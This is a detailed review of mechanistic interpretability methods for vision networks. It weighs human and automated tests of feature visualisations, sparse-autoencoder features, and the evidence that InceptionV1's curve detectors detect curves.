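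Scores of 82% and 92% are high, but they are weak evidence of which description a viewer has in mind. Suppose a channel detects stripes, and the two photographs show a baseball on grass and a bowl of soup. A viewer will choose correctly whether they take the reference images to mean "stripes", "baseball" or "grass". If "baseball" and "stripes" led to the same choice on 95 trials out of 100, a viewer who wrongly had "baseball" in mind could still score 95%.

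### Covering part of a photograph

The occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closer to the choice between baseballs and stripes. Participants saw a photograph that strongly excited a channel and two copies of that photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy excited the channel more.

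Both copies show the same scene, so the viewer has to know which part of it matters. If one square covers the stitching on a baseball and the other covers an equal area of plain leather, someone who thinks the channel detects stripes has a reason to prefer the copy that still shows the stitching, while someone who thinks it detects balls has no reason to prefer either.

The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them one kind of reference image or none. Those who saw synthetic images answered correctly on 68±4% of trials, compared with 60±3% for those who had no references. People scored 66% to 67% with the other three kinds, which were ImageNet photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers also took the test and did at most six percentage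 points better than the recruits, so carelessness or confusion about the task can't explain much of the difficulty.

People could score 60% without references because they could guess from the photograph. The rule "choose the copy in which the main object is uncovered" gets about 63%, and so does the rule "choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform area". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends subtracting this kind of success when judging an explanation. It defines an explanation's utility as

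$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

In the occlusion task, synthetic images raised people's accuracy from 60% without references to 68%, a gain of 8 percentage points. In the earlier task, where accuracy without references was close to 50%, the gain was roughly 30 points. So synthetic images help people a lot in telling the photographs that activate a channel most from those that activate it least, but very little in finding which part of a photograph matters for the activation.

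That is evidence against the claim that synthetic images show people the cause of a unit's response. It is weaker evidence about any particular pair of descriptions, such as "baseball" and "stripes", because the researchers chose where to put the squares by their effect on the activation, not by what they covered. On many trials one square may have hidden the whole ball and the other a patch of lawn, in which case both descriptions predict the same answer. A large square also can't cover stitching without covering a lot of leather.

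### Larger networks and harder queries

Both experiments used GoogLeNet. In a larger network, with more units available, each unit might have a clearer function. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the easier task, choosing between two photographs, on nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

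With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. The synthetic images for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples contain less noise and were more helpful than those for the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better.

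The researchers then made the queries harder for two of the networks. The strongly activating photograph had been one of the very strongest in ImageNet. They replaced it with one from the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than 99 in 100 photographs did, and made the weakly activating photograph less extreme in the same way. They kept the same references. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references and nearly to chance with synthetic images. Units that had been easy before were not necessarily easy with the harder queries.

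Viewers may have done worse because they misread the references, or because they read them correctly but the references didn't cover the kind of image in the query. The researchers argue against the second explanation by pointing out that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump for the most extreme images. I find this only partly convincing. If baseballs excite a unit to around 10 and other striped things to around 5, their activations can overlap enough to form one smooth curve, and someone who has seen only baseballs still couldn't tell whether a striped deckchair would excite the unit.

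### A program that only compares pictures

Tests with people are expensive. The 2023 experiment cost at least $12,000 for fewer than a thousand units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that works only by similarity. It uses DreamSim, a network whose makers tuned it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. For a query photograph *q*, the program averages its similarity to the high references $E^+$ and subtracts its average similarity to the low references $E^-$:

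$$\Delta(q) = \mathrm{sim}(q, E^+) - \mathrm{sim}(q, E^-)$$

It does this for both queries and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly,

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when the difference is zero, and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose a baseball is similar to the high references to degree 0.7 and to the low ones to degree 0.3, while the soup scores 0.2 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.4 for the baseball and −0.3 for the soup, and the program favours the baseball. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

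The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores on units that people had already judged. The researchers estimate that random variation in the human scores would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.82. They also tested 236 new participants on the units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that the program rated easiest and hardest. As predicted, people did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

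This result should change how we interpret the human scores, because the program predicts them quite accurately without any concept of a baseball, a stripe or a unit, and without any hypothesis about what the references have in common. Participants may well have formed such hypotheses, but they didn't need to. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had identified the correct image. Matching by overall similarity would explain how people can succeed with references that they couldn't describe.

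The way the program combines similarities also matters for polysemantic units. If half of a unit's top photographs show cats and half show cars, a new photograph of a car might have a similarity of 0.8 to the cars and 0.2 to the cats, which averages 0.5. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which used a forerunner of the method, compared each query with the nearest of nine photographs, which would give 0.8 here. The unit would therefore look much easier to interpret under the nearest-photograph rule than under averaging, although its responses and images are the same.

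Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a network's original units and directions found by sparse autoencoders. One network that they followed through training scored above chance before training began, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. An untrained network can therefore produce images that are easy to match even though it has learned nothing, which resembles what Heap and colleagues found with random language models.

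### Pointing and describing

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more basic problem with asking people to choose between two photographs. They repeated the task for two networks but replaced the high references with photographs ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000, which show almost nothing about what excites a unit. People should then have been guessing and scored about 50%, but they were right on 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, because they could still compare the queries with the low references and reject the one that matched.

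This advantage varies between networks, so correcting for it can reverse their ranking. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above. The 2021 scores probably also include some success by elimination, at least where participants saw low references.

Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the choice between two photographs. They applied sparse autoencoders to six vision transformers and showed 377 people a sheet of images for each resulting feature. Each sheet contained a synthetic image made by MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps of where the feature was active in them. In one experiment, people then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a place of average activity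 scored 50, and one on the most active place scored 100. In the other, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
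| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. The last four networks are foundation models, which researchers train for general use, and all four did worse on clicking and agreement than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst and agreed about least. Feeling that one has understood an image is therefore poor evidence of having understood the feature. This is also a reason for caution about studies that only ask whether a feature looks interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, had 16 people answer "Yes", "Maybe"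 or "No" for each feature, but two people who both answered "Yes" may have had quite different properties in mind.

The best predictor of success was how concentrated a feature's activity was. Of the six networks, those whose features were active in small regions had higher clicking scores, with a correlation of 0.91. Viewers may find such features easier because they can look at one small region. A feature with widespread activity might detect an equally definite property, such as the overall lighting, that viewers can't point to.

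These methods do not rule out rival descriptions. Someone who thinks "baseball" and someone who thinks "stripes" will click in nearly the same place, because the stitching is on the ball. Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to check whether each description was plausible, comparing it with crops from the nine photographs. But that tests whether the description fits the images the person just saw. "Song titles" would have passed a similar test for neuron 221 in BERT. Because everyone saw synthetic images and photographs together, we also can't tell how much the synthetic images contributed.

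### Machine-written descriptions

Network Dissection (2017), by Bau and others, used a program to label units several years before people took part in these experiments. It starts from photographs in which people have marked the regions that belong to each of a fixed list of concepts. It compares those regions with the places where a unit is active, and gives the unit the label of the concept that overlaps best, if the overlap is large enough. The resulting label is determinate only relative to the list. If the list contains "dog" and not "fur", a fur detector can at best be labelled a dog detector. Colin and colleagues add that the method conflates interpretability with alignment to a listed concept, which their own results suggest are different.

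Later programs write their own descriptions of units. MILAN, by Hernandez and others (2022), bases each description on the image regions that excite the unit. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, consider such descriptions too broad and too loosely tied to particular places in an image.

In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI introduced an influential test of free descriptions for language models. One language model reads passages with a neuron's activation marked on each word and describes what the neuron responds to. A second model, the simulator, sees only the description and some new text, and predicts the activation for each word on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the other widely used system is EleutherAI's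 Delphi, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 150. It uses open models and the simpler question of whether a passage activates the feature at all.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the simulation test to images. They divide each photograph into a grid, and a captioning model describes every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five strongly activating photographs and infers what they have in common. A simulator then predicts the activations for five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones from their captions alone. They checked the score against people's judgements in a user study. They also compared it with the usual measures for sparse autoencoders in vision, such as how few features are active at once, and found that these measures correlated neither with the score nor with one another.

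The language models receive captions instead of images, so this method can find only what the captions mention. If the caption is "a white ball on a lawn", no later step can recover the ball's stitching. What the captioner tends to describe determines what the images can show this interpreter, just as what a person can recognise determines what they can show her.

### How well can a wrong description score?

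The two invented units from the discussion of maximum activations show how much the score depends on the test images. The stripe unit's activations were 9 to 10 for the three baseballs, 4 to 5 for the zebra, deckchair and candy cane, and 0.5 or less for the other three photographs. Suppose the simulator predicts 10 for a complete fit to the description, 5 for a partial fit and 0 for everything else.

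| Description of the stripe unit | Score on all nine photographs | Score without the zebra, deckchair and candy cane |
|---|---|---|
| "Baseballs" | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| "Striped things" | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
| "Stripes, most of all a baseball's stitching" | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Without the three striped objects, the descriptions make identical predictions and get identical scores. Random photographs will usually lack such objects, so a test set of top images and random images will probably also fail to distinguish the descriptions. With all nine photographs, "baseballs" scores higher than "striped things", even though it predicts no response to a zebra, because correlation depends heavily on getting the extremes right. Only the graded description scores very well, and a test must include intermediate activations to show its advantage.

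A simulator may also score well without using the description. If five of ten test images have captions about baseballs and the other five are about unrelated things, it could predict that the baseball images are the ones that activate the unit strongly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts of this general kind in evaluation data. One could check for this by giving the simulator a description of some other unit and seeing how far the score falls. An earlier study of language models, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), illustrates why such checks matter. A new method raised its automated score for lists of words even when the lists came from randomly generated matrices, and most of the directions it examined were no more interpretable than random ones.

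All of these descriptions are about what excites a unit. In 2025 Gur-Arieh and others proposed output-centric descriptions, which characterise a feature by its effect on a language model's output. One way to find this effect is to strengthen the feature and observe which words become more likely. The choice between the two kinds of description corresponds to the disagreement between Neander and Millikan, so a description that predicts a unit's activations perfectly could still be wrong by Millikan's standard.

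### Success, agreement and failure

If an interpreter can predict a unit's activations from images, the images contain information about the unit that the interpreter can use. It is well established that synthetic images give people such information, at least about extreme activations. Successful prediction doesn't show that the interpreter has found the property the unit detects, or that anyone else would find the same content in the images. DreamSim predicts activations using a measure of similarity, a caption-based simulator uses words, and a participant may use a mixture of both, so the same images may give them different information.

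Agreement between viewers looks like better evidence of a definite content, but people can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the unit. In the occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. The values were at most about 0.40. Of the simple strategies that the researchers compared with participants, the one that agreed with them most used a program that predicts where people look. So some of the agreement between people probably came from shared habits of attention, since people who find the same part of a photograph striking will tend to think that covering it matters. The models CLIP and DreamSim learned partly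 from human captions and judgements, so their agreement with people isn't independent confirmation either.

Participants who had seen synthetic images agreed with one another less than those who had seen photographs. The researchers suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar. The lower agreement gives some support to the view that the content of synthetic images varies between viewers. The support is indirect because two people may both read an image as "fur" and still disagree about which square covers more fur.

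Failure to predict a channel's response is also ambiguous. Borowski and colleagues found that, for one channel in layer mixed4d, only four of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with photographs. For a channel in mixed5b, the results were reversed. Both channels were predictable from one kind of image, so the low scores must have come from the other kind of image or from what viewers could do with it. For another channel, small eyes appeared in both the high and the low synthetic references, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for the important feature.

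### A test that could separate the descriptions

None of these experiments kept the images the same while varying what the interpreters could recognise, and none chose queries for which rival descriptions imply different answers. An experiment that did both would give much more direct evidence about whether the images have a determinate content.

The ball unit and the stripe unit have identical top photographs. Researchers could look for pairs of real units like this, with nearly the same exemplars but different responses to lower-ranked photographs. They would show participants the shared exemplars and ask which of two other photographs, such as a plain white ball and a deckchair, the unit responds to more. The ball unit responds more to the ball, and the stripe unit more to the deckchair. Other trials, with a baseball and a bowl of soup, would have the same answer for both units and would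 check that participants were paying attention.

With the exemplars alone, participants can't do well on both units, because they see the same information for each and the correct answers are opposite. If 80% choose the deckchair, they will score 80% for the stripe unit and 20% for the ball unit. The researchers would then add each unit's synthetic image. If optimisation isolates causes, as claimed, participants should now choose the deckchair more often for the stripe unit and the plain ball more often for the ball unit. If their choices stay the same, the synthetic images haven't helped them tell the units apart, even if the images look clear.

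The groups of participants should differ in a relevant ability. For example, one group could know baseball well and the other hardly at all. The researchers would confirm this with ordinary photographs before showing anyone the images for a unit. The results below are invented, and all concern the stripe unit.

| Baseball followers choosing the deckchair | Other people choosing the deckchair | What the result would suggest |
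|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Both groups read the images as showing stripes, and this is correct |
| 20% | 85% | What the images convey depends on what viewers can recognise |
| 10% | 10% | Both groups read the images in the same way and are wrong about the unit |
| 50% | 50% | Viewers have no common reading, or no reading at all |

The second row is compatible with the images having determinate content relative to each class of viewers. For the last row, repeating the question with other balls and other striped things would show whether each person answers consistently. Somebody who chooses the ball every time has a definite reading, even if half of the group disagrees with her, but if her choices vary at random, she probably has none.

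The researchers would have to correct for simple preferences. If everyone chose the more familiar object on 90% of trials, whatever the references showed, two people would give the same answer on 82% of trials by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which corresponds to a kappa of zero. Some participants should also see references from the middle of the activation range, as in Colin and colleagues' control. An untrained network would be another useful comparison, and *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses one in an experiment where people match groups of 24 images that come from the same channel.

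Researchers could also give the test to programs, because they can control what a program has learned. They could train two copies of a similarity network on the same photographs, except that one collection would contain no baseballs. Any consistent difference between the two copies' choices would then be due to the missing baseballs. The cause would be harder to isolate in people, because baseball followers differ from other people in many ways besides their knowledge of baseball.

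Even this test would cover only descriptions that somebody had thought of. The researchers could therefore add photographs drawn at random from each level of the unit's activation, and check whether the people who passed the first part could also rank them by activation.

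## Units identified by several independent kinds of evidence

For a few units, researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence about what the unit detects. The best-known examples are the curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these units detect curves, only two of which are based on feature visualisations or dataset exemplars.

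There are ten of these neurons. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation, so one might respond to the top of a circle and another to its left side. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, divide the claim that they detect curves into four parts:

- Causality: curves excite the neurons, and not something that merely accompanies curves.
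- Generality: the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neurons have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover every orientation.

This division is useful because different rival interpretations contradict different claims. If a neuron detected clocks, the causality claim would be false. If it detected only thin black arcs, curves really would excite it, but the generality claim would be false.

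### Photographs from the whole range

Synthetic images made for these neurons always show curves, even when researchers reward differences between the images. Cammarata and colleagues take this as strong evidence that no neuron in the family prefers two kinds of input about equally. They add that a neuron could still respond weakly to another kind of input, so they also studied how one neuron, 3b:379, responds to ImageNet photographs.

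The network computes a sum for each neuron and replaces it with zero if it is negative. For 3b:379, the sum averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. The researchers drew photographs at random from every level of this sum, including negative levels. The highest values came from clean curves like the one in the synthetic image. Slightly positive values came from curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The lowest values came from curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. This counts against the description "round things", because a curve facing the wrong way lowers the sum more than an image with no curve.

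Many of the images that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks. To find out whether the clock or its curved rim mattered, Cammarata and colleagues used attribution, which traces a response back to its sources. The unit sums the previous layer's activations, each multiplied by a weight, so these products show exactly how much each earlier neuron contributed. The researchers then synthesised an image to excite the contributing neurons, and it showed the curves in the photograph.

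Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But strong activations are rare, so most of the neuron's positive responses are weak, and many of these were to images he had not labelled as curves. The researchers therefore estimated how much each kind of image contributed to the neuron's total activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.

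The remaining 45% is a lot for a neuron with supposedly one function. Cammarata and colleagues explain it by labelling errors and by noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Attribution revealed subtle curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated, and the researchers suggest that the neuron sometimes detects curves better than a person can. This may be right, but the attribution pictures are weak evidence for it. They show whatever excites the contributing neurons, and the neurons with the strongest connections to 3b:379 are themselves line and curve detectors, so a picture could contain a curve even if the photograph did not. Hiding faint curves in some noisy images but not others would be a better test, because the researchers would know which images contained a curve.

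### Drawn curves

Photographs don't come with labels for orientation or radius, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves and varied both, as is standard in visual neuroscience. The most effective drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. A drawn arc has no numerals or hands, so this result excludes "clocks" more directly than attribution does. The neurons also kept responding when the colour changed and whether or not the shape was filled, which excludes descriptions such as "dark arcs on a light background".

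The description "any shape with an edge at the right orientation" is harder to exclude, because curve detectors respond weakly to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. A straight edge is in effect a curve with an infinite radius. To test this description, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles. A neuron responded when either arm of the angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. They then rounded off the corner in steps, and the strongest response grew with each step. This favours "curves" over "edges at the right orientation", although the researchers admit they could not draw every possible shape.

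Rotation also separates curves from lines, because a straight line looks the same after half a turn, while an arc then curves the opposite way. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) analyses mixed3b with a dictionary trained on rotated versions of images. It finds that curve features match themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature matches itself after half a turn.

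Cammarata and colleagues also rotated photographs that excited one of the detectors. As that detector's response weakened, the response of the next detector in the family grew. *Zoom In* calls this test joint tuning. It is demanding because it uses the description of one neuron to predict how another will respond. If a neuron had been responding to the glass of a clock, there would be no reason for another neuron's response to grow at the right angle.

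Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawings sometimes changed the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve" therefore predicts the general pattern of responses quite well but can be badly wrong about a particular image.

Simple shapes can also leave out something that a unit responds to in photographs. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested units in AlexNet with 362 shapes that physiologists had used to study V4, a visual area in monkeys' brains. A model based on the curvature of outlines described some units well. But the best photographs excited those units more than the shapes did, so the model probably misses part of what drives them.

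### Reading the weights

Every test so far samples the neuron's responses, but the weights determine all of them. A made-up curve detector shows how one can read a description from the weights. The detector takes input from three positions in a row. At each position, neurons in the previous layer detect a falling line, a flat line, a rising line or nothing. The detector adds 1 each for a falling line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a rising line on the right. It subtracts 1 each for a rising line on the left and a falling line on the right. It then subtracts 1.5 from the total and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

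| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | falling | flat | rising | 3 | 1.5 |
| V | falling | nothing | rising | 2 | 0.5 |
| Flat line | flat | flat | flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rising line | rising | rising | rising | 0 | 0 |
| Frown | rising | flat | falling | −1 | 0 |

Each of three positions has four possibilities, so there are 64 possible inputs. Only eight activate the detector, and each of those contains at least two of the three parts of a smile. Because the 64 inputs are all the possible ones, the detector can't have a hidden second cause. A set of exemplars could show this only if it included all 64.

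The real weights have a similar pattern. Olah and colleagues describe a five-by-five grid of weights connecting a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one in mixed3b. If the two neurons respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the curve, so the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve at each point. If they respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. This explains the order of the photographs, with opposing curves at the bottom, and makes an accidental connection with clocks very unlikely.

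But 3b:379 has far more than eight weights, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many small ones. They saw no sign of a second cause among these. Many small weights can still add up, so the argument shows that any other cause would have to be rare or weak, but it doesn't rule one out.

The next layer provides evidence about how the network uses the curve detectors. Its detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from them in the way one would expect. On a theory like Millikan's, where a state's content depends on the systems that use it, this is the most important evidence. If the curve detectors had fed only into a clock detector, "part of a clock" would have been a serious candidate for their content, even though drawn arcs excite them.

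Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, checked their understanding of InceptionV1's weights by building a replacement. They used the ideas they had found there to set the weights of a small network, with about 50,000 parameters, by hand. The new network's curve neurons responded much as the natural ones do to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. This rules out the possibility that their description of the weights was too vague to produce the behaviour, or that it described a mechanism that doesn't work.

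InceptionV1 may not work in exactly the same way, since different weights can produce similar responses. The hand-made neurons also lack the originals' tolerance of colour and texture, so they reproduce only part of the originals' generality. Swapping them into InceptionV1 and measuring how its classifications change is a stricter test than comparing activations for drawings, because the later layers depend on the neurons' responses to photographs.

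Weights can also help distinguish between possible descriptions of more complicated units. A neuron that responds to dogs' heads might need the eyes, fur and snout in the right places, or it might respond to them in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues traced one such neuron through four layers. They found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, before a later neuron combined them. The weights of units that join a head to a neck make them respond to the head only on the correct side. The synthetic image for the dog-head neuron had an impossible geometry, so it would have been a poor guide to whether the arrangement mattered.

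### What the images contributed

Once researchers know that drawn arcs excite a neuron and can see why in its weights, a feature visualisation of a curve adds little evidence that the neuron responds to curves. Five of the seven arguments would remain without the visualisations and the dataset exemplars, although the visualisations contributed in other ways.

The hypothesis about curve neurons came from feature visualisations and dataset exemplars. Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, and then spent months testing them. Images can be even more useful when they suggest a description nobody would have guessed. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These high-low frequency detectors seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred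 background, and the methods that worked on curve detectors can also test that description.

The synthetic images also revealed details that researchers would have been unlikely to draw. In the images for curve detectors, short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and see it in several networks, including some trained on photographs of places. They don't know why it happens. The lines could correspond to the spokes of wheels or the marks around a clock, they could help the network detect fur, or they could be a side effect of an easy way of building a curve detector. If they help detect fur, that complicates the claim that the neurons have a single function.

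Dataset exemplars sometimes change the description of a unit that was based on drawn stimuli, rather than just illustrating it. When tested with drawn curves, neuron 4a:406, in the layer after mixed3b, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responds to curves at two other angles. Its dataset exemplars are photographs showing the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they call the choice between an abstract shape and an object a judgement call.

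Researchers also rely on images when they read weights, because they often use synthetic images to label the neurons that the weights connect. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) recommends images over words for this purpose. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and the phrase "floppy ear" hides those differences. But anyone who misreads the image for an earlier neuron will also misread the weights that lead from it. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can check each label by following the connections back to the input. This would be far more work for a neuron twenty layers deep, and reading its weights would be less independent of the images.

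### Features in language models

Researchers have made similar cases for features in language models, using passages of text instead of images. In 2023, Bricken and others at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single-layer language model and found a feature whose strongest examples were in Arabic script. Those examples alone can't show whether the feature also responds to Hebrew, so the team compared its activations across a large body of text with an independent estimate of how likely the text was to be Arabic. Strong activations matched the estimate much better than weak ones. The team also found that the feature made Arabic characters more likely in the model's output, which is evidence of how the model uses the feature.

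In 2024, Templeton and others at Anthropic studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had a language model grade how relevant passages were to the bridge at different levels of the feature's activation. They then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude described itself as the bridge.

Specificity is easier to test in text than in images when a program can check the answer, such as whether a character is Arabic. It is harder to judge whether a passage about San Francisco fog is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Interventions provide evidence of how the network uses a unit, which exemplars and synthetic images cannot. But setting a unit to ten times its normal maximum may show how the network behaves in a state it never normally enters, as may a synthetic image that excites a unit far more than any photograph does.

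### One curve or many

The ten known curve detector neurons in InceptionV1 leave gaps in the range of orientations they cover, including two large ones. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting directions with drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. For her dataset exemplars, she sampled photographs from ten equal intervals of activation, to avoid being misled by the photographs that produced the strongest activations.

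Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. To test whether this last direction was a mistake, she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The direction that responded to both orientations became weaker, and the other two became stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate features, but it shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents her results as examples and doesn't claim to show how common such cases are.

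In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, question whether separate curve detectors are the right units. They argue that the neurons and Gorton's directions are both fragments of a single representation of curves. They find this representation with a block-sparse featurizer, a dictionary whose entries are groups of directions instead of single directions. A group's overall strength shows that a curve is present, and the balance of activity within the group shows which way the curve faces. One group stayed active for curves at every orientation.

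They gave the group 16 dimensions, swept a drawn curve through a full circle and broke the group's activity down into waves. The first wave repeats once per turn, the second twice and the third three times, and these accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. (Since enough waves can describe any repeating pattern, they also compared the result with a baseline.) An invented neuron shows how these waves could produce a detector for a single orientation. Suppose it adds them together with equal weights, where *θ* is the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation:

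$$r(\theta) = \cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$$

The sum is 3 for a perfect match, about 1.4 for a curve 30° away, and close to zero or negative from 45° onwards, so the neuron looks like an ordinary curve detector. A neuron that used only the second wave would respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. Fel and colleagues suggest that this explains why some neurons respond to both.

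They conclude that the large number of curve features is an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. That seems plausible for Gorton's directions, since their number depends on the size of the dictionary. It is less plausible for the ten neurons, which are parts of the network with their own incoming and outgoing weights, regardless of the dictionary. Neuron 3b:379 still responds to curves at one orientation. It is unclear whether the later layers use it as a separate detector or only as part of a pattern across all ten.

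Blocks have some independent support. On artificial data with a known structure, they recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each component, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the researchers generated those data using the same assumptions they had built into the blocks, so the test shows that the method works if those assumptions are right.

If many features in other networks have this form, a single image will describe them badly. Fel and colleagues found that the average block in DINOv3, a recent vision network, occupies about three dimensions, even when they allow it 16. In one block, synthetic images change gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets as the target moves through the block. Any one of those images would be accurate but would suggest too narrow a description.

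They tested another block, which seemed to represent light, by rendering twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun around and above them. The block's strength followed the measured brightness. Cammarata and colleagues used much the same test for curves. The test works for light because a renderer can vary the light while keeping the objects the same. It would be hard to do the same for a feature such as "looks like a photograph of a wedding", because nobody knows how to vary only that.

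### Synthesised images for biological neurons

Neuroscientists have also used synthesised images to excite living neurons. In 2019, Ponce and others recorded from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Nobody can compute derivatives for a living neuron, so they searched by trial and error. They showed a monkey images from a generator network, kept the input codes of the images that made the neuron fire most, and combined and altered those codes to make the next set. The final images often excited neurons more than any of the photographs they tried. In the same year, Bashivan and others fitted an artificial network to recordings from the visual area V4 and used the network's derivatives to design images. Many recording sites in monkeys responded more strongly to these images than to natural photographs.

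These experiments show beyond reasonable doubt that the images are effective at making the neurons fire, but not what the neurons detect. Some of the images contained shapes somewhat like parts of faces, and others were textures that are hard to name. Cammarata and colleagues mention that a similar procedure for a V4 neuron produced a circle with lines sticking out of it. This might show that combing also occurs in brains, or that the neuron prefers something like a sun or a flower. The picture is an equally effective stimulus whichever description is right.

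Other recordings from V4 show that some images excite a neuron and others suppress its firing, and that predicting the neuron's responses requires both kinds. The suppressing images may also help describe a unit, as opposing curves did for 3b:379.

### Few units, chosen for their clarity

Curve detectors are an unusually favourable case. Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly because curves are easy to draw and because these neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to follow all their connections. They expected to study ten of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons in a week, but the work took months. Olah and colleagues point out that the same seven kinds of test can apply to other features, but that drawing suitable stimuli takes much more effort for something like a dog's head, for which they suggest a three-dimensional model. So we can't infer from the success with curves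 how many other units have such clear descriptions.

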